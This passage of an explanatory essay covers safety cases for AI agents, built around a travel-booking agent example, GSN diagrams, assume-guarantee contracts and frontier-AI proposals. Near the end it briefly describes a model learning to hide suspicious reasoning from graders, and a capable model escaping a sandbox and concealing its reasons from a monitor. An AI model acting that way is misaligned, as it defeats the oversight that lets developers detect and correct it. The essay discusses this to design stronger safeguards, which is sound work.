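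This is plausible but weak evidence, because the researchers chose the metrics that fit each incident after they knew what had gone wrong, and didn't test the agents as they were before the incidents. With twelve metrics to choose from, almost any failure will match at least one, and NIST's list would probably fit the incidents just as well. The researchers fixed their list of metrics before running their own experiments, which makes it harder to choose metrics that favour a conclusion but doesn't show that the scores predict failures in service.

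A stronger test would check whether the dimension scores predict later failures better than accuracy alone. Researchers could score a few dozen agents, put them to work on real requests, and record every failure and the number of requests. Robustness to rewording would be useful to measure separately if, among equally accurate agents, those with low robustness scores later misunderstood more customers. If they didn't, the travel company could drop that test and spend the money on another.

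Divisions by cause need a different test, such as having several engineers independently assign the same 100 incident records to failure levels. If the engineers rarely agreed, the levels would be a poor basis for statistics. The levels could still be useful for repairs if engineers who used them prevented more repeat failures than engineers who didn't. For a list like NIST's, the test is whether it helps people notice harms they would otherwise have missed, and how much extra work it takes.

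Such comparisons need the field records that Pan and colleagues found missing and think researchers need more than another taxonomy. Until companies publish these records, researchers can show that a division is clear and measurable, but not that it predicts what will go wrong.

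## Combining separate evidence into one safety argument

The travel company now has four results for its agent: 30,000 clean refund runs, an STPA of hotel changes, a report from people who attacked the agent for two weeks, and a proof that the refund limit works. A manager still has to decide whether the agent may serve customers. She can't add the results up, because they concern different questions and may not even come from the same version of the agent.

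In many dangerous industries, the operator has to justify such a decision with a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment".

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil did the same after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. With safety cases, the regulator sets goals and the operator decides how to meet them, which helps when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

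### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the agent pays a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record, such as the 30,000 clean runs. The argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the reasons are that the runs were a random sample of the requests the agent will get, that the testers could recognise a wrong refund, and that the company is still using the version they tested. If any of these reasons is false, the claim can be wrong even if the evidence is accurate.

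Engineers can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Without that argument, a reviewer can't see which step to question.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim is a goal, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, in a parallelogram, explains how several smaller goals support a larger one. A solution, in a circle, refers to evidence. Other symbols record the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions accepted without proof. Feakins and colleagues stress that a solution must refer to data or results, such as a test report, and can't be another claim, such as "testing was thorough". They cite evidence from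 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

### A small case for the travel agent

Suppose the company will accept one wrong refund in 10,000 requests and one traveller a year whom the agent leaves without a room. In outline, its case might look like this:

- Goal: the agent is acceptably safe for refunds and hotel changes
  - Context: single bookings, requests in English, September's model, instructions and tools
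  - Strategy: argue from four kinds of evidence, then show that they fit together
    - Reliability goal: the agent pays a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests
      - Solution: record of 30,000 clean runs
    - Hazard goal: every known way to leave a traveller without a room has a working control
      - Solutions: STPA, test report for each control
    - Security goal: an outsider with two weeks and ordinary access can't defeat those controls
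      - Solutions: threat model, attackers' report
    - Monitoring goal: a gate blocks excess refunds and any cancellation that comes before a new booking
      - Solutions: proof of the gate's code, check of the agent's permissions
    - Joining goal: all this evidence describes the same system, and no part breaks an assumption that another part needs
      - Solutions: configuration record, list of assumptions, tests of the complete system

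The reliability evidence alone can't show that the system meets the limit on stranded travellers. Even if the testers had also checked for travellers without a room and found none in 30,000 runs, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or about 36 stranded travellers a year. The argument that the system meets this limit therefore depends mainly on the gate.

Including security in a safety case is a choice. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them. The travel company needs a security branch in its safety case because a forged message could cancel a room just as a mistake could. The company could cover the theft of its sales figures in a separate security case.

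The joining goal is the most likely to have no owner. One team can run the refund tests and another can arrange the attacks, but neither would normally check the other's assumptions.

### Modules and contracts

When a case is too large for one team, engineers divide it into modules and record what each module needs from the others. They can write this as an assume-guarantee contract, in which a part promises a certain behaviour provided that the other parts keep their promises. For a hotel change, the contracts might be:

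| Part | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Booking tool | whoever requests a room will confirm it within 30 minutes | to show a room as "booked" once the hotel accepts the request |
| Gate | a room shown as "booked" will be available tonight | to block a cancellation until another room is booked |
| Agent | the gate will block any cancellation that would strand a traveller | to settle each request by the quickest permitted route |

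Contracts let a team replace its part without repeating everybody else's work, as long as the new part's assumptions are no stronger than the old one's and its guarantees are no weaker. Otherwise, the other teams have to check whether they can still rely on the new part.

The contracts in the table contain a mistake that separate tests would miss, because each part passes its own tests. The gate's team tests the gate on thousands of stored bookings, and it never allows a cancellation unless another room is marked "booked". The booking tool's team checks that "booked" appears when a hotel accepts a request and that an unconfirmed room lapses after 30 minutes, as the hotels' terms require.

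At 11 p.m. a traveller asks to move to an airport hotel. The agent requests a room, the hotel accepts, and the tool shows the room as "booked". The gate then allows the agent to cancel the old room, and the agent tells the traveller that the change is complete. Nobody confirms the new room, so at 11.30 the hotel gives it to someone else. The traveller now has no room, which the company's rule of booking before cancelling was meant to prevent.

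The gate treated "booked" as a firm reservation, but the tool also used the word for a temporary hold. A test of the complete system might have missed this too if it stopped when the agent reported success, half an hour before the hold expired. The company could make the gate require the hotel's confirmation number instead of the word "booked".

Pan and colleagues describe a similar failure in maintenance work. An assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed on its own.

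### When separate evidence combines

Separate pieces of evidence support one conclusion only if each assumption has either a matching promise from another part or its own evidence. The promise and the assumption must match in meaning as well as wording, as the "booked" example shows. An assumption about the outside world, such as that hotels honour confirmed bookings, needs evidence from the outside world.

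The evidence for each part must also cover the inputs that the other parts will send it. If the refund team tested the agent with short, tidy booking records but the live tool returns long ones with staff notes, the refund result doesn't apply to the combined system.

Guarantees that depend on each other need care when combined. Suppose the agent guarantees that its next command will be valid if all the gate's replies so far have been valid, and the gate guarantees that its next reply will be valid if all the agent's commands so far have been valid. If both start correctly, neither can be the first to go wrong, so every command and reply will be valid. But this reasoning works only for safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite point. Suppose instead that the agent guarantees to book a room eventually once the payment service releases the money, and the payment service guarantees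 to release the money eventually once the agent has booked. Both can then wait forever without violating their guarantees.

The contracts must also cover every way one part can affect another. For ordinary programs, engineers look for shared memory, shared data and competition for processor time. In an agent, the text the language model reads is another shared resource. A longer reply from the booking tool might push the refund rules out of the part of the conversation the model can still read, even though the two are unconnected in the design.

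Finally, a case that multiplies the failure probabilities of two protections needs evidence of how often they fail together.

### How evidence expires

A safety case describes a particular configuration of a system. Pan and colleagues want the written argument to list the changes that require new evidence, and they want the operator to retest the parts that a change affects. Identifying those parts is often the hardest step.

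Suppose the travel company makes three changes in different months. Its supplier replaces the language model, a programmer adds a tool that issues travel vouchers, and a manager adds "settle late-night requests as quickly as possible" to the agent's instructions. Each change affects the case differently:

| Goal | New model | Voucher tool | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | repeat the 30,000 runs | repeat the runs | repeat the runs |
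| Hazards | keep the list of unsafe commands, retest controls that rely on the model | analyse the new command, retest controls that rely on the model | keep the list, retest controls that rely on the model |
| Security | repeat the attacks | add vouchers to the threat model, repeat the attacks | repeat attacks that depend on wording |
| Monitoring | keep the proof | include vouchers in the refund limit, then prove it again | keep the proof |
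| Joining | check what other parts assume about the agent | check every assumption about payments and about the agent | check what other parts assume about the agent |

The voucher tool requires new refund runs, even for customers who never receive a voucher, because the model has to read a description of the tool, and this text can change how it uses the other tools. The proof of the refund limit is still valid, since the code still adds up cash refunds correctly. But it no longer supports the claim, because the agent can now refund £300 and issue a £300 voucher as well.

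The new instruction could strand a traveller, even though it looks like the smallest change. Suppose the company had fixed the temporary-hold problem by telling the agent to confirm every room, without changing the gate. An agent told to hurry might skip the confirmation. If the gate requires a confirmation number instead, no instruction to the agent can remove that protection.

A short test after a small change can quickly reject a bad change, but a clean result can't restore the claim that the agent pays fewer than 1 wrong refund in 10,000 requests. Suppose a change makes an agent ten times worse, from one wrong refund in 20,000 requests to one in 2,000. A test of 3,000 requests would still have a 22% chance of finding no wrong refunds.

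Certified software changes less often than AI agents, and engineers can usually trace the effects of a change more easily. Approval is expensive, which gives aircraft makers a reason to release changes in batches. For critical aircraft software, developers keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. When a function changes, engineers can follow these links, look for other functions that use the same data or processor time, and rerun the relevant tests. They can still miss an effect, but they start with a definite list of what to check. Nobody can make such a list for a sentence in an agent's instructions, because the sentence may affect the model's output on every request.

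Aircraft and language models also differ in the kind of evidence available. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. A company that buys access to a language model knows little about how the supplier made it, so most of its evidence comes from tests, which a new version can suddenly make obsolete.

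### Proposals for AI systems

Safety cases for AI have developed along two lines, one of which deals with products that have a definite job. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address. It also requires developers to monitor the product in service for signs that a claim in the case is false. It doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for driving.

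The other line deals with the most capable general-purpose models, often before anyone knows how customers will use them. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists sixteen arguments a developer might use and rates them for practicality, maximum strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on inability, the argument that a system is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that a dangerous capability won't cause unacceptable harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could already break into computer systems, so an inability argument would not have worked for that capability.

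*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one such argument for a model that developers train to be honest through a debate game. It rests on four claims: the model has become good at the game, good play implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim is an assumption about the setting, so it may be true for an agent that suggests restaurants but false for one that cancels hotel rooms. The third claim is needed because earlier evidence of honesty may stop applying. The plan is to keep training the model during use so that it stays honest, but this training also keeps changing the model. The argument depends on research problems that the paper describes as open.

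The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") tries to connect the two lines. Habli and colleagues divide the safety case into GSN modules on ethics, the safety of the whole system, models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. They argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. For example, a model that explains how to make a biological weapon contributes to harm only if someone has the intention and resources to use the explanation. A claim about the model therefore has to be connected to claims about who can use it and what resources they have.

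Feakins, Habli and colleagues think that much work on frontier models uses the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. They say this work concentrates on showing that a finished model does nothing bad in tests, whereas established safety cases begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. They also object to the separate "pretraining safety case" that Hilton, Buhl and colleagues propose in a later paper also called *Safety Cases*, because decisions at different stages affect each other.

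That objection is right about the danger, but it doesn't rule out modules, which the BIG argument also uses. Suppose one team shows that a model's training data contained no instructions for making a weapon. A second team may then assume that the model can't provide any. If a third team gives the model a web search tool, the assumption fails. Separate cases can work if somebody is responsible for finding such conflicts.

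In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but apply only to frontier reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models.

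One of the guidelines protects an assumption about training that monitoring relies on. OpenAI's monitors check the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the guidelines recommend hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score the model. If the graders saw it and gave low scores for suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. The training results would look better, but the monitors would have lost the information they need.

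By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. As a model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. This is the joining goal in the travel company's case. The judgement is difficult because a capable model could defeat several protections at once, for example by escaping a sandbox and hiding its reasons from the monitor.

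### Criticism and replies

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. They write that industries adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. The effect is hard to study because industries often introduced safety cases after a disaster, when they were also changing equipment, training and inspection. Any of these changes could have caused a later fall in accidents.

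Safety cases also seldom state how much confidence a reader should have in the conclusion. In sketches published in 2024, Anthropic wrote that a case should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it gave none. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that some methods do represent uncertainty explicitly. Stating uncertainty matters because a long case can be weak even if each claim in it looks fairly convincing. Suppose a reviewer thinks each of the travel company's five supporting goals has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false would be 23% if the doubts were independent, and could be as high as 25% if they were not. With twenty such claims, also independent, it would be 64%. The reviewer's 5% is itself a judgement, so putting numbers into a case can make it look more precise than it is.

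Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the problem. But that principle compares a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents, and no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone would still have to decide how small a probability is acceptable.

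The best-known criticism is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the loss, said that this safety case "missed obvious risks". He described a culture of "paper safety", with long documents written on the assumption that the system was safe and with little use of operators' knowledge. Offshore safety cases are still criticised for their length. Hazards Forum puts them at 400 to 800 pages and says very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

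Haddon-Cave's review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name might have changed how people wrote the documents, but contractors hired to write them would have known no more about the aircraft.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* applies the criticism to AI companies. It argues that writing a safety case would put researchers in the mindset of defending their model, particularly since the company probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case. It recommends instead a risk report that collects evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views, and is reviewed by outsiders with no financial conflict.

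The main argument against this proposal is about the burden of proof. A lack of evidence counts against release if a company must show that its model is safe, but the company can benefit from not looking for evidence if critics must show that the model is dangerous. Redwood Research agrees that the burden should be on developers, but expects a requirement for safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that a badly argued case would stop a company. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. This describes good practice, but doesn't explain why a company under commercial pressure would follow it.

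Redwood Research suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise. The travel company could, with little effort, give its case to someone outside the project and ask for the strongest argument that the agent is unsafe. A reviewer who asked what each team meant by "booked" could have found the temporary hold before a traveller did.
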